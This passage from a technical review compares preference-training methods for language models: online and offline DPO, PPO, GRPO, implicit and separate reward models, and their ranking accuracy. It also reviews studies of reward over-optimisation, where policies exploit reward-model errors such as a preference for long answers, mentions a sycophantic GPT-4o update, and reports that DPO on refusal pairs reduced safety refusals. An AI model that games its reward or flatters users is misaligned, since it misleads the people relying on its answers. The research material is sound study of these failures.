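Adding a separate judge improved the result by 4.7 points with fixed answers and 5.9 with fresh ones. Using fresh answers improved it by 3.5 points without a separate judge and 4.7 with one. The four results aren't perfectly comparable, because DP3O trains on the judge's probabilities while the iterative methods in the table train on definite choices.

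The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same preference pairs, so it had no advantage in size or data. Other experiments are less strictly controlled. If the reward model has learned from many more comparisons than offline DPO receives, one would expect it to help, so the result is little evidence about whether a separate reward model is better than a reward defined by the policy.

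Iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in the last of its three rounds, each of which used a third of the prompts. Its average win rate was 41.2% after the first round, 61.8% after the second and 72.7% after the third.

These results don't contradict the small benefit that Ivison and colleagues got from better reward models. Ivison and colleagues compared one separate reward model with another, while Zhang and colleagues compared training with a separate reward model to training without one.

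### Online DPO against reinforcement learning in 2026

When online DPO uses a separate judge and fresh answers, it differs from PPO and GRPO mainly in how it updates the policy. In February 2026, He et al. compared these methods using Qwen2-7B. Every online method learned from the judgments of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a much larger chat model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts per task. The table gives the average win rate at each method's best checkpoint, over three training runs. SLiC is a direct alignment method that uses the hinge loss.

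| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Offline SimPO | 64.6% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Online IPO | 76.3% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| Online SLiC | 78.3% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
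| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Moving DPO online raised its mean by about 8 points. Replacing online DPO with GRPO added only 1.5 more, and replacing it with RLOO made no real difference. GRPO scored higher than online DPO on summarisation and harmlessness but lower on helpfulness. Leaving aside DAR, which the researchers designed themselves, the results give little reason to prefer reinforcement learning to an online direct alignment method.

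On helpfulness, PPO scored slightly below offline DPO and about 6 points below offline SimPO, an exception to the paper's conclusion that all the online methods beat the offline ones. The researchers chose SimPO's settings by its performance on this task, which may have raised its score.

PPO's poor results may be due more to its settings than to the method. He et al. made four passes over each batch of answers, whereas Ivison et al. had found that more than one pass made PPO unstable. The modified versions with two KL penalties, which did much better than standard PPO, made a single pass and used a learning rate three times as high. These changes may therefore account for some of the second penalty's apparent benefit.

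The chat model also gave different feedback to the two groups, with numerical scores for the reinforcement-learning methods and choices between two answers for the online direct methods. For harmlessness, its scores agreed with human preferences 73.9% of the time and its choices 67.2% of the time. This difference should have favoured RLOO and GRPO, which makes online DPO's nearly equal results more impressive.

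DAR has a large lead even though, unlike the other methods in the table, it never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer. Doing so doesn't seem essential, at least with fresh answers. But copying the best answers was not enough in a separate test with a trained reward model, where a model repeatedly fine-tuned on the best of four answers won only 49.8% of comparisons with the starting model.

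The other methods also made small gains in that test, with RLOO winning 52.3% of comparisons, GRPO 50.5% and DAR 54.2%. The starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had already gone through instruction training, so it probably had less room for improvement than the base model in the main experiment. The order of RLOO and GRPO also changed in a test with the newer Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5.1 as the final judge, where RLOO averaged 76.7% and GRPO 75.2%.

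### Which comparisons isolate a cause

The table shows what differs between the two policies in each comparison. A "separate judge" is a model or program, other than the policy, that scores or labels the answers used in training.

| Comparison | Separate judge | Freshness of answers | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: PPO and offline DPO | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Xu and colleagues: PPO and iterative DPO | Same | Differs somewhat | Differs |
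| Ivison and colleagues: PPO and offline DPO | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Tang and colleagues: online and offline IPO | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Tang and colleagues: original and shuffled order | Same | Differs | Same |
| Zhang and colleagues: DP3O and DPO | Differs | Same | Same |
| Zhang and colleagues: iterative DPO with two kinds of labels | Differs | Same | Same |
| He and colleagues: GRPO and online DPO | Same | Same | Differs |

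The rows with only one difference are evidence that fresh answers help and that a separate judge also helps. The evidence for a better optimiser is weaker, and unequal tuning could affect it the most. He and colleagues searched for a good KL coefficient for each reinforcement-learning method but took the settings for the online direct methods from Guo and colleagues' earlier work. They also trained the direct methods for five passes over the prompts, compared with one or two for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size throughout, but identical settings may not suit every method equally well.

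Automatic judges are a problem for all these experiments. When Ivison and colleagues weakened PPO's KL penalty, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose while its accuracy in maths fell. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 was also AlpacaEval's judge, so the policy was partly trained to match the judge's preferences. With longer training, the AlpacaEval score kept rising over three passes through the prompts, but the ability to follow precise instructions peaked after half a pass, so a study that used only AlpacaEval would have chosen a different policy.

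Answer length can also mislead a judge. When He and colleagues weakened the pull towards the starting model in DAR, performance and answer length both rose. With no pull at all, the answers became needlessly long and 8% of them did not end properly. Without a correction for length, a method may therefore get a higher win rate because it lets the policy write more.

The policies were also small, with none above 13 billion parameters outside the programming experiments. Tang and colleagues report that larger policies didn't remove the advantage of online training, though their experiments began at well under a billion parameters. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, PPO worked better with larger models. On introductory problems, it lowered the score by 0.6 points with 7 billion parameters, but raised it by 2.7 with 13 billion and 5.8 with 34 billion. Iterative DPO made the model worse at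 every size.

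## Experiments comparing the two as judges of text

A trained policy depends on its reward, the answers it trained on and the optimiser. To compare the rewards alone, researchers can test them on preference pairs that neither saw in training. A reward's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

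In the fairest version, a separate reward model and a policy-defined reward start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B as starting models. They trained both on one preference dataset, then tested them on unseen pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages their results over the three models.

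| Training data | Same dataset: policy-defined | Same dataset: separate model | Other datasets: policy-defined | Other datasets: separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

Separate reward models and rewards defined by the policy performed about equally on familiar data, where the separate model did better in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the separate model did better more than 90% of the time, by an average of about 3 points.

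The other datasets differed in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. They trained rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. They also kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 8B write new answers. The separate model did better in both tests. The second test is closer to RLHF, where a reward scores answers from a policy that keeps changing.

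### What the public benchmarks add

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Its chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so a reward can't do well just by favouring length. Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma 2B rewards on it.

| Training data | Policy-defined reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 60.1% | 56.3% |
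| HH-RLHF | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8% | 69.4% |

After training on Chatbot Arena, the policy-defined reward scored higher overall than the separate reward model, mainly because it scored 73.6% on reasoning, compared with 62.0% for the separate model. After training on UltraFeedback, the separate model scored higher on reasoning, with 83.0% compared with 71.7%.

*RewardBench*'s own results were more favorable to DPO models, which did well on every section except one of pairs from older datasets. But those results compared finished models that developers had trained on different data, so they are weak evidence about which kind of reward judges text better.

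*RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style, controlled for training data. It used the 13-billion-parameter models from Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO. Across four training datasets, the DPO models scored between 57.5% and 62.1% and outperformed the separate reward models trained on the same pairs. This is the opposite of Lin and colleagues' main finding. *RM-Bench* suggests that the reference policy helps by adjusting each score for how likely the answer was before DPO training.

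*RewardBench* provides some support for this, since it found that DPO models ranked answers clearly worse without the reference policy's probabilities. But that only shows that a policy trained with a reference needs it at test time, and a policy trained without one might rank answers just as well.

Newer benchmarks include RewardBench 2 and reWordBench, both from 2025. reWordBench alters the wording of test items to see whether a reward model's judgments change. These benchmarks help developers choose among finished reward models, but finding out which kind of reward learns more from a given dataset requires training both kinds on it. The controlled comparisons above used models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

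### One optimiser, with and without a reward model

A better judge could also produce a better policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their equivalence theorem predicts no benefit from a reward model that learns from the same pairs as the policy, so they tried to match its assumptions as closely as they could:

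1. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries.
2. From that starting point, they trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model on the same 92,900 or so human comparisons.
3. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from a policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst.

Both versions used DPO with identical settings, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. When both versions started from the fine-tuned model, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap changed little when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons.

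An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. This comparison is less fair than the first, because the online round used the DPO policy as its new reference while the second pass kept the old one. The new reference lets the policy move further from where it started.

GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain the result. The researchers also scored each policy on how well it fitted the human comparisons, with a KL penalty measured on the policy's own summaries, and the online round improved this score too.

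### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the online advantage and found problems with five of them.

Fresh answers, sampled from the current policy, might be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded from their experiments. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels add no new information about preferences, and that with unlimited computation one could work out the best policy for its reward without such sampling. They ran no experiment to test this argument, and it leaves open whether fresh answers help a real optimiser, which has limited computation.

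Offline DPO might also be poor at keeping the policy near the reference. Against this, SimPO does well with no reference policy, and Swamy and colleagues used the same form of regularisation online and offline. The second point is weaker than it looks, because DPO restrains the policy only through the answers it trains on, and those answers differed between online and offline training.

Another possibility is that offline training is a harder optimisation problem. Both versions used the same optimiser and took the same number of steps, but extra answers could still make a good policy easier to find, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the solution is already fixed. To check, the researchers nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts from the fine-tuning data, but the win rate hardly changed.

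Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, using only summaries from the fine-tuned model and labels from GPT-4o. An online round still improved the DPO policy, but online training that started from the fine-tuned model did only about as well as offline DPO. They expected this, because the reward model was just relabelling answers from the same source. The result should still give pause to those who doubt the value of fresh answers, since the first-round advantage disappeared once the offline answers also came from the starting policy.

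The last of the five is that reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers, as Lin and colleagues found. Swamy and colleagues added a third kind of reward, based on the policy's log-probabilities with no reference policy. On unseen pairs from the same dataset, the separate model did best, the reward without a reference came second and DPO's reward came last. The same order emerged when each reward picked the best of N summaries, as N grew. So the separate model does generalise better, but it was already ahead on familiar data, and this explanation doesn't say why. (The order also counts against *RM-Bench*'s suggestion that the reference policy helps, at least for summarisation.)

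### Judging may be simpler than writing

They keep the explanation behind their maze comparison, which is that judging an answer is simpler than producing one, so fitting a simple reward first narrows the search for a policy. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty a generation–verification gap.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them by varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

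They also looked for tasks on which online training should lose its advantage. One was to summarise each post in two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training summaries and judged the results. A round of online training raised the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

For the other task, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A perfect judge would need the human-written summary for each post, and anything with that summary could copy it, so judging should be as hard as writing. The online round did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

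Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. The researchers sampled 25 two-word summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which probably yielded few distinct ones to choose between. With ROUGE-L, the reward model's input did not include the human-written summary, so the model may just have been a bad judge.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with enough human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues found that it didn't narrow in their experiments, and they infer that the dataset was still far too small. They may be right, but then the constant gap doesn't test the hypothesis.

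### A judge that cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proving that a policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. The policy-defined reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy, and an extremely unlikely answer can become thousands of times more likely and still almost never appear.

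Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts. A new policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 22,000, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. With β = 0.1, every correct answer now has a reward about 1 higher than every incorrect answer, so the ranking is perfect, but the new policy still solves the problem only about once in 45 million attempts.

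They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one becomes very hard as networks grow. Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect route through a network of ten points. The researchers trained both kinds of reward from Pythia 1B on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200.

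The policy-defined reward had a ranking accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the separate model, a difference of two or three pairs. But the policy never generated a correct route, even for the networks in its training data.

### Rewards tied to particular words

Razin and colleagues blame the policy-defined reward's dependence on exact wording. To see how this arises, suppose that training changes only a network's last layer and leaves its hidden states fixed. After one update on a preference pair, the separate model's reward for some other answer y changes in proportion to

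h(y) · (h(y_c) − h(y_r))

where h is the hidden state at the end of an answer. The reward rises if the hidden state of y is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Hidden states carry a good deal of information about meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer will usually gain reward as well.

A policy's output layer, by contrast, has a separate list of weights for each token. Suppose the labeller chose "yes" over "no" as the one-word answer to a question. An update changes only the weights for those two words. The ratio between the probabilities of "sure" and "never" does not change, however long training continues, so the policy-defined reward remains equal for both. The separate model can learn to give "sure" a higher reward than "never" if the hidden state for "sure" resembles the one for "yes".

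The proof covers one-token answers with fixed hidden states. Under these conditions, the policy-defined reward ranks unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy, while a separate reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer answers, training on a chosen answer can even lower the policy-defined reward of its paraphrases. The change in an answer's reward is a sum over every pairing of one of its tokens with a token from the training pair. Matching tokens in similar contexts move the reward in the same direction as the training answer's reward. Different tokens that could fill the same place often move it in the opposite direction, because they compete for the same probability.

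Razin and colleagues produced an extreme case of this with questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate model was still perfect, but the policy-defined reward ranked the answers almost exactly backwards and was right only about 2% of the time. Real datasets contain far more than eight wordings, so the effect is probably smaller there.

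### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In their larger experiment, the researchers trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the rewards on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on two new subjects, mathematics and programming. In a second version, they trained on mathematics, and the new subjects were general chat and programming. The figures are average ranking accuracies.

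| Training data | Test | Policy-defined reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs, same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and programming | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics | Unseen pairs, same dataset | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from *RewardBench* | 51.5% | 98.8% |
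| Mathematics | General chat and programming | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The separate model did better when the wording changed, though rewording hurt it too. Its 10.6-point lead on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs also fits the explanation, because unseen answers express similar content in different words. The gap was largest after training on mathematics, when the policy-defined reward fell almost to chance on a different set of mathematics problems while the separate model stayed close to perfect.

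When the subject changed, the policy-defined reward did about as well or better. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' results. Their Gemma 2B policy-defined reward, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored about 72% on *RewardBench*'s reasoning section, close to Razin and colleagues' 72.0%. But their separate reward model scored 83%, compared with 62.1% for Razin and colleagues' models. The tests overlap but aren't identical, and the starting models and training settings differed, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

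Razin and colleagues also tested whether two other differences between the rewards caused the gap. Removing the reference policy didn't close it, and neither did training the separate model on the hidden states of every token in an answer instead of only the last.

A third kind of judge takes the answer followed by a question about whether the answer is good, and its reward is the probability of the token "Yes". This judge uses an ordinary output layer, yet it handled rewording about as well as the linear head did. The weakness therefore seems to come from adding up the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, not from the output layer.

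### Do the two explanations conflict?

Studies disagree about why the separate reward model ranks answers better. Swamy and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy on unseen summaries to the policy having to learn something more complex. The Hamiltonian-cycle result rules out the simplest version of that explanation, that a policy can't judge well until it can write well.

But Hamiltonian cycles may be an unusually easy case for a policy-defined reward. In the ideal solution, the value of an opening depends on how often the reference policy would finish it correctly. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and β = 0.1.

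| Chance of finishing correctly, opening A | Chance of finishing correctly, opening B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.004 | 0.002 |

When correct Hamiltonian cycles are very rare, the early tokens have almost no value to learn. The policy can leave nearly all the scoring to the last few tokens, when the route is almost complete and easy to check. Good summaries are much more common, so the policy has to learn which openings tend to lead to them. A policy-defined reward could still be harder to learn for summarisation, even though it doesn't have to be for Hamiltonian cycles.

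The explanations are compatible for the finished policies. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may help explain why two-stage RLHF often beats DPO, and add that DPO's dependence on wording may be another reason. A reward model that depends less on wording should label new answers more accurately, which would help online training whether or not judging is simpler than writing.

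The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a judge gains nothing from recognising a paraphrase, and the wording explanation also predicts no online advantage. The two-word summaries fit Swamy and colleagues' explanation better. A short summary can easily contain unfamiliar words, so if wording were the cause, the separate model should have kept its advantage. Neither explanation predicts that a policy-defined reward will do 10 points better on mathematics and programming.

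One way to separate them would be to add paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers to DPO's training data. If wording is the main problem, the gap should shrink considerably.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy measures how well a reward orders answers that someone else has supplied. How well a policy-defined reward does this can be very different from how well the policy writes its own answers, as the Hamiltonian-cycle policy shows.

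Pairwise accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. One reward ranks them B, A, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Each gets two of the three pairs right, but best-of-three sampling returns B with the first reward and A with the second. Mistakes near the top matter most, because both best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour the answers with the highest scores.

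Even a reward that ranks a policy's answers perfectly makes a plain policy-gradient method learn slowly if the scores are nearly the same, because the advantages are then close to zero. Razin and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair, in units of each reward's standard deviation. On unseen UltraFeedback pairs, the gap was 1.01 for the separate model and 0.81 for the policy-defined reward. The separate model's larger gap is a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

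Experiments that go on to train a policy give mixed results on whether a more accurate judge produces a better policy. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label answers for two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma 2B. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after offline DPO to 13.9% with the separate model, which was the more accurate judge, and to 11.1% with the policy-defined reward. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO experiments, however, the reward model with the higher *RewardBench* score produced a slightly worse policy.

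## Experiments on what goes wrong under heavy optimisation

A reward can rank most test pairs correctly and still be a poor target for training, because training moves the policy towards the answers that the reward overrates. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries eventually got worse as the learned reward rose. Measuring this decline in detail with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so later researchers have mostly used models as judges.

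### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality. They called it the gold model. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold model scored pairs of answers from a policy, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the chosen one. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
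2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons.
3. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

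best-of-N: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

This report writes a and b for the coefficients that the paper calls α and β, because β already stands for the KL coefficient here. A larger a means more improvement early on, and a larger b means an earlier decline. Each method has its own values of a and b.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 148 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples the divergence is 9 and the gain is only 0.75, so a developer would generate about 150 times as many samples and get worse answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

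Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Policy size had little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

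The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence, but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from a reward model's mistakes but doesn't help the policy avoid them.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline alone. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still tends to mean a better answer. For quality to fall, the proxy must systematically overrate the answers that optimisation finds, such as very long ones.

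### How much more data helps

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias returned to this design with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could achieve.

The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M). On this curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much gain as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires 50 times as many new labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), but a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

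They explain the slow growth with a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best a policy can do is pick the highest-quality one. The expected value of the highest of 2M draws is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is about 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

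The policy's KL divergence, K, sets another limit, √(2K). To balance the two limits, K should grow with log M, where M is the amount of data, so K should rise by only about 0.7 each time the data doubles. A developer who allows much more divergence risks over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy. Their reweighting approximates the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, so their results don't include errors that PPO might add.

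### Ensembles and fresh labels

A developer can train several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and use the average or minimum of their scores for each answer. Suppose three models score answer A at 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and answer B at 5.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The first model alone scores B higher, but A has the higher average (2.9 to 2.5) and the higher minimum (2.8 to 1.0). Where the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so using the minimum discourages the policy from exploiting an error that only one model makes.

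Ensembles of reward models can't correct an error that all their members share. If every model learned from labels that favour long answers, they may all overrate the same long answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) both found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles don't eliminate it.

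Another remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If a and b stay the same and a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b d log k. They derived this from the fitted curve and didn't test it.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model gives a response the same score every time, whereas people make mistakes and disagree. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared some errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would have raised both scores, which would have looked like real improvement.

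Human labels can also differ from what people want. Labellers may choose an answer that only looks correct, or one that flatters them, a problem made familiar by the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of 2025. A gold model trained on such labels learns these errors, but the experiments treat its scores as correct. They therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is only part of the over-optimisation that a developer would face with people.

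### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it avoids overoptimisation when trained to summarise Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

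With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When β was small, most policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO kept the policies closer to the reference and was less prone to over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter models got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

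Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-N curve, did about equally well. The data therefore show that win rates rise and then fall, but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

GPT-4's bias toward long answers could have hidden part of the decline if the later policies wrote longer ones. The larger models' better results suggest that scale helps, but the experiments stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and a somewhat larger model can still fail severely. In 2026 tests with Llama 3.1 8B, part of a safety study described below, DPO's answers deteriorated badly when β was 0.01.

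### How a reward can fail when nobody queries it

In two-stage RLHF, the policy generates an unfamiliar answer, the reward model scores it too highly, and the next update makes it more likely. Offline DPO does not score new answers, so this sequence does not occur. But if training happens to make a bad answer much more probable, its policy-defined reward is high by definition, so the error in the reward is also the error in the policy.

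The preference pairs do little to prevent this. As in the earlier three-answer example, a policy can fit the comparisons of A with B perfectly and still give nearly all its probability to C, which nobody has judged.

This shows only that bad solutions exist, and ordinary training might avoid them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small network on an artificial task with a short sequence of choices. They first fine-tuned it on the chosen sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference pair. With all three methods, the probability of both sequences in the pair fell, and some sequences that were not in the data gained substantial probability.

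### When both answers become less likely

The same loss of probability occurs in language models. In the preference pair used throughout, the reference policy assigned log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen answer and −45 to the rejected one. We can compare two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen answer rises | Both answers fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer's log-probability | −38 | −42 |
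| Rejected answer's log-probability | −50 | −54 |
| Chosen answer's probability | 7.4 times as high as before | About a seventh of what it was |
| Rejected answer's probability | About 1/150 of what it was | About 1/8,100 of what it was |
| Gap between the log-ratios | 7 | 7 |
| DPO loss | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The right-hand column shows likelihood displacement with no change in the loss. Other answers must have gained the probability that these two lost. That amount is tiny, since exp(−40) is about 4 in a billion billion, but the displacement matters because the policy's parameters are shared, so an update that makes one wording less likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

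Some decline in the likelihood of the chosen answers is normal. If the reference policy was fine-tuned on these answers until it imitated them well, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the chosen answers must become less likely on average as the trained policy moves away from the reference. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only later.

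Whether displacement does harm depends on which answers gain probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which a model responds to a statement with a single token that indicates whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

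| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

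The change in the top row is harmless, because "yes" means the same thing with different capitalisation or a leading space. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. This happened when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. IPO gave similar results, so its fixed target for the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

### Why an opposite answer can gain

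A language model computes each token's score by multiplying its hidden state by that token's list of output weights. Suppose there are only three tokens, each with two weights, and training changes the hidden state but not the weights. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the weights for "No" minus the weights for "Never". With the weights below, that direction is (1, 0.5). The last column shows the result of moving two steps along it.

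| Token | Weights | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13.5% |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0.5) | −3.5 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86.5% |

"No" is now much further ahead of "Never", which is the aim of DPO, but "Yes" has gained far more than either. The first weight roughly represents agreement. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards agreement. In a real model the output weights change too, which pushes the chosen token up further, so displacement isn't inevitable.

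For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen answer's tokens, and H_r the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

A high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. The researchers ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and in every model they tested, the chosen answer's probability fell more in the groups with higher scores. In the groups with the lowest scores, it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

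### Training on refusals that reduces refusals

Similar pairs are common when a developer tries to make an already cautious model safer. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B chat models each write two replies to every harmful request, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one.

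DPO on these pairs made both models less safe. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and both fell by similar amounts on unseen requests. The models had written the replies themselves, so a mismatch between the dataset and the starting policy can't explain the drop in refusals.

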